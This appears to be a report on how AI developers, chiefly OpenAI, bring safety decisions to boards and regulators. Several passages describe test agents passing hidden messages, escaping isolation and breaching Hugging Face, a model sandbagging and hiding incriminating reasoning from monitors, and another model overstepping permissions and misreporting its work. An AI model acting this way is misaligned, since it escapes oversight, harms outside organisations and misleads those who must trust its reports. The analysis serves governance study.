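- Senior leaders then review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
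- The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.
- Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

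The dissent report applies Leveson's advice directly by giving one person the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. It will be less valuable if that person's next promotion depends on the leader of the training run, because the dissenter may then raise only minor objections. The report would also be more useful to the directors if they received it whole, with the training team's response. A summary saying only that the team "addressed the dissent" would lose the content of the disagreement, as happened with the Thiokol engineers' objections.

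Because each person on the list has a veto, colleagues must persuade a worried head of safety that a run is safe enough, whereas under a majority vote the head of safety would have to persuade them that it was dangerous. But everyone on the list is a manager, and managers who work together every day may hesitate to block each other's projects. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not limited to one level of management. He called the full list of guidelines far ahead of current practice, but doubted that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worried about relying on lists of residual risks, because they can include only risks that someone has thought of.

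In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, it wrote that it had introduced new processes "such as safety cases". The company may have made good progress in that time. But "safety case" can now mean either a full argument of the kind nuclear regulators expect or an early attempt at one, so a director who hears the term should ask which is meant.

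Outsiders may soon be able to examine parts of the argument. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for assessments it described as "complementing our safety cases". Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will assess whether training gave models any incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether demanding tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These questions closely resemble the sub-claims of a safety case against scheming, and Apollo will have much better access than DeepMind's reviewers had.

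### Will companies wait for a convincing case?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that safety cases may matter less than their supporters hope. He uses "high-assurance" to mean a thorough, checkable argument that the risk of an existential catastrophe is very low. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, he expects that companies will be unable to make such an argument without slowing down a great deal, and that they will proceed without one because their competitors will.

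Greenblatt also thinks the format could harm the way people reason. A team that has to show low risk may concentrate on defending that conclusion instead of gathering evidence about how large the risk is and how to reduce it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risk gathered throughout development, so his criticism applies to the thin version that AI researchers have adopted. Their reply answers his point about the format but not his prediction about whether hurried companies will write safety cases, because a fuller case would take longer to write and give them more reason to do without one.

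Events in 2026 count partly against Greenblatt's prediction. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security reported. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to exceed its instructions. The company was therefore willing to stop at considerable cost, but it did so because of an incident and bad test results. The prediction concerns a harder situation, in which the test results look acceptable, nobody can show that the risk is very low, and a rival is about to launch.

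OpenAI seems to recognise the difficulty, and at the end of November it proposed that all developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Until such standards exist, each company decides how good a safety case has to be. If a training run cannot continue without one and the evidence is not good enough, managers can either stop the run or accept a weaker case. A board could make it easier to see when managers accept a weaker case by asking for the required level of confidence in writing before the team starts writing, and by allowing the team to report that it tried to make the argument and failed.

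## What is known of how AI companies have put safety choices to their boards?

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. Its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a co-founder later sued the company, and in 2026 its AI agents broke into another company. These events produced interviews, sworn testimony and technical reports. The evidence varies in reliability, and much of it comes from people who had fallen out with each other.

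### Four episodes from 2022 and 2023

In 2022 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, was one of its independent directors until the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter.

Bret Taylor, who had since become chair, and Larry Summers, another new director, replied in *The Economist*. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection.

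Taylor and Summers' reply does not contradict Toner's main claim, but it does offer an innocent explanation. Managers might not have told the board because they saw the launch as a new way to use an old model. A rule that sent only new models to the board would not have covered the launch, even though ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months.

*The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a board meeting in the winter of 2022 about three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman told the directors that all three had been approved by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body shared with Microsoft that reviewed certain releases before launch. Toner asked for the documents and found that only one had been approved.

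Hagey's account relies on interviews, not sworn evidence. On the podcast, Toner made the broader accusation that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' account in general terms and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Altman may also have confused a review in progress with an approval. Whatever the reason, if Hagey is right, Toner's request for proof kept the directors from believing something false about two of the three features. Her request took very little effort, because it was only about whether a document existed.

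Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Hagey writes that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not mention this during a long board meeting, and that an employee told one of the directors as she was leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to *The New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model without prior review.

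This is probably the best-supported of the four episodes, because Microsoft eventually confirmed the test despite having a reason to deny it. Its admission does not show how much Altman knew at the time of the meeting or why he did not raise the test.

The last episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, testified about it in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to press reports of the 2026 trial, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department did not think the model needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board. She said she then checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who gave a different account. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no.

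Altman also testified. Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and he said he believed so, according to reports from the court. That general answer does not settle what he said to Murati about one model. Murati now runs a rival company, which is a reason for some caution about her evidence, but she supported Altman's return in 2023, so she was not simply a long-standing opponent.

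Altman's alleged statement to Murati concerned whether a review was necessary, and was not a presentation to the board. If Murati had accepted it, a board paper could have truthfully reported that the model had completed every required review.

### The WilmerHale review and the directors' own evidence

When the old board dismissed Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

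WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

OpenAI's leaders have cited these findings in response to Toner. But why the directors dismissed Altman is a separate question from whether he had informed them accurately. Directors could lose trust in a chief executive for misdescribing a safety review even if they thought the product was safe. The published summary does not go through the four episodes, so it neither confirms nor refutes the former directors' account of them.

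WilmerHale also criticised the old board for deciding quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer the directors' concerns. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her claims with several of the people they concerned, and he kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear.

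Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had relied too much on second-hand knowledge. The independent directors had suspected that the chief executive was giving them a selective picture, but the memo they used to judge him was also selective, though it may have been right on the main points. People who warn a board about management also choose what to include, so directors have the same reasons to ask them for the other side as they do to ask management.

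### Two formal delays and many requests for data

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require OpenAI to delay or halt a release, was set up after these events. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that on many other occasions it had caused delays by asking for information or more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

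Kolter's testimony is the strongest public evidence that the committee has affected releases, because he gave it under oath and was describing his own work. But he was also a director of an organisation that Musk was suing, so he had a reason to present its oversight as effective. Not For Private Gain accepts that the committee has used its powers but notes that the public does not know when or why. Without the names of the models, outsiders cannot tell whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether they made the releases safer.

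The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee's judgement, or that the committee asks only for things they are willing to give. A list of the committee's requests, including any it considered but dropped, would help to show which explanation is right.

Requests for data deserve as much attention as the formal delays because they can change what directors believe, while a vote only turns their existing beliefs into a decision. Requests also let the committee choose the question, which gives managers less control over which tests are run.

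In an invented example, a committee approves a release only if it is at least 80% confident that the model is adequately safe. It can vote immediately or first ask for a two-week test. Every adequately safe model would pass the test, but so would one in four of those that are not.

| Confidence before the test | If the committee votes now | If it asks for the test first |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | It refuses every model, although three in four are adequate | It approves 81% of models, and 92% of those are adequate |
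| 85% | It approves every model, although 15% are inadequate | It approves 89% of models, and 96% of those are adequate |

The test helps whichever way the committee would have voted. It takes two weeks, which is worthwhile if mistakes are serious enough.

Asking how a model performed on a certain test is also easier for a director than voting against its release. The burden of proof stays with the people who want the release, because the director only has to admit to not knowing the result, not claim that the evidence is inadequate. The director does not risk losing a vote either, and managers who refuse to answer look as if they have something to hide.

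The mildness of a request for information is also a weakness, because managers can end the delay by supplying an answer, even a poor one. The committee then has to ask again or take a position. Directors who dislike confrontation could keep asking for data when they should refuse. A request also leaves less of a public trace than a refusal, so outsiders may think a committee has done nothing when it has caused several delays, or credit it with delays that were only slow paperwork.

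A committee's request for data can delay a release only if the release waits for the answer. Kolter's description of a "final review" suggests that at least some launches did wait, which partly clarifies whether a release can go ahead if the committee has not responded. It does not show that every release must wait, because managers may have waited voluntarily or only for certain models.

The committee's ability to ask good questions also depends on its time and staff. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's work covered "the entire swath" of safety and security issues, from existential risks to the effects of chatbots on mental health (Fortune, 2025). At the trial, he confirmed that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Not For Private Gain links these hires to a group that OpenAI announced in March 2026, most visibly for grant-making and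 general operations.

Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, was also asked in testimony whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, and he indicated that it did not. He called it a grant-making organisation and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant that safety researchers work for the company, which is sensible. But a committee that oversees those researchers' managers still needs someone to help it check their work, and his answer did not identify anyone.

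Most of the foundation's directors had other reasons to want OpenAI to do well. Not For Private Gain counted ten directors in September 2026, of whom nine also sat on the company's board. Six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, such as running a business that buys its services. These ties make it harder to assume that a director who reads a favourable report will look for reasons to doubt it, though they do not show that anyone misjudged a release.

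### What did the committee know before the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while employees were testing models inside the company. The directors were not deciding whether to release a model at the time, but several of the employees' decisions affected outsiders as much as a release could.

The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack software, so OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during training in May, agents had begun leaving each other messages in a service that stored software packages. They also found a way to use that service to reach the internet.

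An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The security team blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The evaluations then resumed. By 8 July the agents had restored their message board and internet access. Three days later they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

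OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The May observation had not reached them in a form they could use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several warning signs.

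The people in charge did not know about the warning, so they could not have told the SSC about it. As in the Columbia case, it was lost well below the top of the organisation, and even an honest and careful board paper in early July might have left it out. The decision of 27 June is different, because staff knew enough by then to consider stopping the evaluation and advised against stopping. It is not known whether anyone told the committee about that choice, or whether OpenAI's rules required anyone to.

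OpenAI (2026) first described the committee's role after the incident on 21 July, when it announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from" the SSC. It was also regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their impact. A week later, it added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. It gave no date for when it first told the committee about the intrusion or the earlier escapes.

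Oversight of a review can take different forms. If the committee helped decide which questions the investigators asked, it could have looked into the choices of late May and June. If it mainly received briefings and then the finished findings, managers had more control over what it learned. "Their impact" is also ambiguous, since the restrictions both reduced the risk of another escape and slowed research. A briefing that measured the lost research time precisely but described the risk only in general terms would make the restrictions' drawbacks more prominent than their benefits.

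OpenAI's first public account also shows how much an early briefing could have missed. On 21 July OpenAI described models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. It did not mention the message board or the sighting in May. According to the later timeline, OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI connected the alert to the attack on 20 July. The early account could have been sincere, because the investigation had just begun, but a director who relied on it would have underestimated how long the company had been receiving warnings.

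In September the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask when the committee learned of the breaches and what role it had played in the investigation. He also asked whether OpenAI or its board had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. These questions matter because "oversight" could describe either a committee that changed the company's response or one that heard about it afterwards.

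### The pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI stopped various kinds of work between July and September. It called several of these decisions pauses, though they varied widely in scope.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Individual projects, once they met new controls |
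| For two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other research, then smaller-scale training |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to gather evidence about alignment |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Work on Astra that did |
| September | Training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools | Uses that fell outside this description |

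Most of these details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the company's posts before and after it. A director who hears that the company has "paused" needs to ask what it has paused and what would allow the work to restart. The restart is arguably the more important decision. Stopping after an attack is easy to defend, but restarting requires someone to judge whether the new safeguards are good enough.

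OpenAI has not said clearly who made that judgement. Its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September attributed the decisions to "we" and did not name the SSC. The chief executive has the final say under the company's framework, but that does not prove who decided in this case. The committee may have been closely involved or may only have been informed. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), so more is known about what OpenAI told the government than about what it told its own committee.

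The same uncertainty applies to the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. By 1 September it had concluded that the model did, and it released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that "we believe" the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Whoever approved the release had less than four weeks from the first warning to decide what safeguards would be sufficient.

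They also lacked a standard written in advance. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, because the company intended to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before making that update. The new safeguards may have been good, but the people who wanted to release Astra were helping to define what counted as safe enough, and the SSC, if it reviewed the decision, had no earlier promise to compare with their proposal.

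The public evidence for the release mostly compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases, while Astra never did.

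These are large improvements, but a comparison with the previous model cannot show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Astra was much better at cyberattacks than Sol, so each request that got through could do more harm. OpenAI also added filters and monitoring around the model to supplement its refusals, so a decision-maker would need to know how often all the layers failed together.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, lists seven findings. The third is that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and the fourth is that OpenAI had broadly deployed monitoring to catch misbehaviour. The fifth is that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

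OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this plainly. It added that most of the evidence came from tests in which people had told the model to evade detection. But directors can take less reassurance from monitoring when a model is harder to monitor, and perhaps less from the alignment tests too. A committee that considered the seven findings one at a time could accept each without noticing how much the fifth weakened two of the others. Public documents do not show how OpenAI presented the findings to the SSC.

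### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "there's a trade-off" for anything to do with safety and alignment, and that the model had not quite met the bar (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

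Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone than its predecessor to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or stopping before finishing a task. But it was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. OpenAI was trying to balance staying within limits against pushing through obstacles.

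That trade-off is real, because an assistant must persist through some obstacles to be useful but is dangerous if it never gives up. Describing the problem as a trade-off can help a decision-maker see that a fix may have a downside. It also suggests that the task is to find the right point between caution and persistence. A company might instead find a training method that improves both, or release the model only for tasks where it can't reach outside services.

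The description fits the other fault less well, which is that GPT-6.1 Astra was also worse at telling users accurately what it had done. A model does not obviously need to mislead people about its work to persist with a difficult task. A board that heard only about a balance between caution and persistence might think the deception was a necessary result of making the model useful, when it could be a separate defect that managers should fix before discussing any trade-off.

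The episode counts in OpenAI's favour, since the company gave up a planned launch because of its own test results. It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly but did not necessarily make it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described it as "seemingly unilateral" and argued that a private company should not have sole responsibility for such choices. He was contrasting the company with the public, so his description does not show whether managers acted without the directors. The SSC might have requested this delay, approved it or only heard about it. The two formal requests in Kolter's testimony cannot include it, because he had testified four months earlier.

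### Three dismissed employees write to the committee

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. They responded with an open letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. All three staff members had done work that the SSC might need to judge a release. Korbak studied whether people can monitor models through their written reasoning, Wang helped lead the programme on safety cases, and Balesni worked on tests of alignment.

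In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside safety organisations. They believed they had acted within OpenAI's norms. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident while OpenAI was still developing its policies for such work. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He had discussed this work with directors and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

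Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She had asked the company to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it had not done so. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by her account, told the executive within minutes. The three also denied being the source of a press report about a new model design that would make reasoning harder to monitor. They said that rumours about a shared board-level memo were circulating and that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

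OpenAI responded on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the researchers were dismissed for raising safety concerns, and wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so.

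Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI's security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak, however, wrote that the company had given his communication with METR as the reason for his dismissal, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

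Neither side made these statements under oath, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company has good reason to protect the design of its models, especially if theft or imitation could help a less careful developer. The three also had good reason to defend their reputations. Even if they broke a rule, dismissing them may have discouraged others from speaking. Employees who cannot see the evidence have to guess which conduct led to the dismissals, and the cautious response is to tell outsiders less.

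There is also evidence that people at OpenAI could disagree openly. The letter describes that openness as part of what had made the company special, but complains that the boundaries had changed without warning. It also mentions that 394 employees had signed a petition for pacing the development of frontier AI. OpenAI's leaders wrote that spirited debate about safety happens every day.

The dispute matters for the SSC even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. A committee without its own analysts can test management's account by listening to employees who disagree with it, but that check weakens if employees think that contacting a director or an outside expert could end their careers. Managers had also investigated people who had criticised some of the company's technical choices, so the SSC would need to scrutinise those managers' report of the investigation as closely as a report on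 a model.

A similar dispute had arisen in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that he had received a formal warning for showing some directors a memo criticising the company's security, and that the company cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI replied that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Again, neither account was given under oath. Whichever is true, an employee who remembered the episode could hesitate to write to a director.

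The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, to set clear rules for working with other organisations, and not to proceed with developments that make its models harder to monitor while it still relies on monitoring for safety. On evaluator access, OpenAI's leaders replied that they were completing the contracts, and the company signed agreements with four organisations the following month. On monitoring, they agreed that the industry, including OpenAI, needed a shared commitment, which is weaker than what the letter requested.

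### Can OpenAI stand for the industry?

Much less is publicly known about how managers presented particular safety choices to the boards of Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI than to OpenAI's board. OpenAI's former directors chose to speak, and a lawsuit made others testify. Without similar events, another company's board papers could stay private for years, whether they were misleading or excellent, so the lack of public evidence does not show that these boards were better or worse informed.

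There is some evidence about Meta, but it concerns the chief executive rather than the board. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit against the company. According to the state, Mark Zuckerberg had allowed minors to use AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversations. A summary of a 2024 meeting recorded his view that the company should frame the matter around choice and non-censorship. Meta replied that the state had picked documents selectively, and that the documents showed Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. If the summary is accurate, Zuckerberg had the final say and was also helping to choose the frame, which differs from the usual picture of managers steering a decision-maker.

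Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, which limits what its directors could do if they disagreed with him. Musk is similarly dominant at xAI. Google DeepMind's founders spent years seeking more independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. In companies like these, even a fair board paper might change little, because the directors who read it cannot easily overrule the people in control.

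Anthropic is the closest comparison, since its policy requires reports to both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its public documents describe what those bodies should receive, but don't show what they did receive. Similarly, OpenAI's framework alone would not have revealed that its committee had caused delays by asking for data.

OpenAI is unusual in ways that could make its record look worse. Its nonprofit board had the power to dismiss a chief executive whom most employees supported, and the attempt gave people on both sides reasons to criticise each other. Investigators and journalists have searched its records far more thoroughly than those of its competitors. Several of the accusations concern its chief executive's honesty and are little evidence about other chief executives.

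Other features probably apply more widely. Any large developer has to decide which launches need a review, and any board can receive a report that omits a warning because the warning never reached the people writing the report. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, as Not For Private Gain note. Those cases began with errors in how the tests were set up and were arguably less serious, but the two companies' directors would have faced some of the same questions about what staff knew and when.

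The OpenAI record is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Toner's request for documents shows that a director can catch a false assurance, but nobody knows how many accurate assurances OpenAI's directors received in the same years. Kolter's two formal delays have the same limitation, because he did not say how many releases the committee had reviewed.

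## What do regulators and outside reviewers see, and who writes their question?

An outside body can often judge a risk more impartially than managers, because it has less to gain from a release. But it answers the question it is given, and the organisation that wants the answer often writes that question and supplies the evidence. Drug regulators and nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI developers began inviting outside reviewers.

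### The FDA's advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a drug. The FDA decides which drugs the committee will consider, writes a briefing document and drafts the questions that members vote on. Its staff and the drug's maker present evidence. The vote does not bind the agency.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compares votes with outcomes from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's decision matched 88% of the votes. The agency granted approval after 97% of favourable votes, but refused it after only 67% of unfavourable ones. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), who looked at 2008 to 2015 and counted differently, found that the agency departed from 22% of recommendations and was usually stricter than the committee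 when it did. Neither study can show how much the votes influenced the agency, because the committee and the FDA's staff examine the same evidence and may reach the same view independently.

A vote on one question may also have little bearing on the decision that follows. In November 2020 the FDA consulted a committee about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Of two large trials, Study 302 had found a benefit and Study 301 had not. In one question, the FDA asked whether Study 302, viewed "without regard for Study 301", provided strong evidence of effectiveness. Some members objected to being told to set aside the failed trial. One member voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain.

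The wording therefore did not persuade the committee, but the choice of question still mattered, because the FDA approved the drug in June 2021 on grounds it had not asked the committee to vote on. The agency reasoned that aducanumab reduced amyloid plaques in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Three committee members resigned in protest.

The FDA has also offered committees a list of options. In July 2010, 33 members voted on what to do about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, which some studies had linked to heart attacks.

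| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Keep selling it and remove the existing warnings | 0 |
| Keep selling it with the existing warnings | 3 |
| Add stronger warnings | 7 |
| Add stronger warnings and restrict its use | 10 |
| Withdraw it | 12 |
| Abstained | 1 |

Withdrawal received the most votes, but 20 members wanted to keep the drug on the market in some form. If every member preferred options closer to their own choice, restriction would have beaten withdrawal by 20 votes to 12 and stronger warnings alone by 22 to 10. The FDA chose restriction. If it had asked only whether to withdraw the drug, the committee would have voted no, and the public would not have learned that 22 of the 33 members wanted something stricter than a new warning.

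FDA committee members used to vote aloud, one after another, so later voters knew what earlier ones had chosen. In guidance issued in 2008, the FDA recommended that members vote simultaneously and then explain their votes. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord used the older votes to estimate that about half the members were willing to follow earlier voters against their own judgement, although this changed a much smaller share of the votes.

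### Davis-Besse: a date halfway between two others

In early 2001, inspectors found cracks around some of the nozzles in the lid of a reactor at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could break off and let the reactor's cooling water escape. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar reactors what they had done to look for such cracks. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December.

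FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the reactor's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, but the agency never issued it. Instead, the NRC accepted FirstEnergy's offer to bring the refuelling forward to 16 February and take precautions such as running the reactor slightly cooler.

The agreed date was almost exactly halfway between the regulator's original date and the company's. Practical limits on refuelling may have influenced it, but one would also expect bargaining to produce a midpoint. The way cracks grow gives no reason to think the midpoint was a safe time to stop.

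When the plant shut down, inspectors found cracked nozzles, as the NRC had feared. In early March, workers repairing one of them found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a roughly football-sized cavity through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, at most about three-eighths of an inch thick, still held back the coolant, and it was not designed to do so.

The NRC had asked about cracks, and its estimate of the risk of waiting covered only cracks, so even a complete and accurate answer would not have covered the corrosion. FirstEnergy also later admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC while trying to persuade it that the plant could run past December. Boric acid deposits had blocked the view during earlier inspections, making them much less complete than the NRC was led to believe. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million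 to avoid prosecution.

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also found that the agency appeared to have informally required absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, although its actual standard was reasonable assurance of safety. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, defended his staff's decision. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had no guidance written for this kind of decision and had underestimated the risk. Even the NRC's low estimate exceeded the level of risk it generally accepted.

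The lining held, so the extra seven weeks did no visible harm. The NRC's pressure also led to the discovery about six weeks earlier than FirstEnergy's plan would have. But nobody who agreed to the February date knew how thin the remaining metal was.

### What the new laws require developers to disclose

AI developers now have to give outsiders far more information than they did in 2023. The requirements differ in whether an outsider learns why a company released a model or only what its tests found.

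| Law or code | What outsiders receive | Reasons for the release | Alternatives considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A report on each covered model, sent to the EU's AI Office | Yes | Not explicitly |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public framework, a public report with each new model, and reports of serious incidents | Only the general method for deciding | No |
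| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | Only the general method for deciding | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | The duty to hold an audit does not itself require them | The same |

The EU code requires the most detailed reasons for going ahead with a model. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", a signatory must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what safety margins it has allowed. It must also give the conditions under which that explanation would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders contributed. An honest account might well mention a limited release that staff proposed and executives rejected, but a company could also leave that option out and still describe the meetings and approvals accurately.

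The AI Office receives this report, while the public may see only a summary. The report has to stay current, so OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due in less than a month.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires more public disclosure than the EU code but less explanation of any single decision. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Its report on each new model must summarise the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators, but it need not say why the developer thought those results good enough. The developer must also send California's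 Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which is relevant to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Developers must generally report serious safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The rule clearly covers a misstated result, but it is harder to apply when a company reports every number correctly and chooses a flattering comparison.

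The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the regulator would have had to judge whether a release was reasonable. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report a serious incident. State officials will therefore mainly check whether a company has published and followed its own rules.

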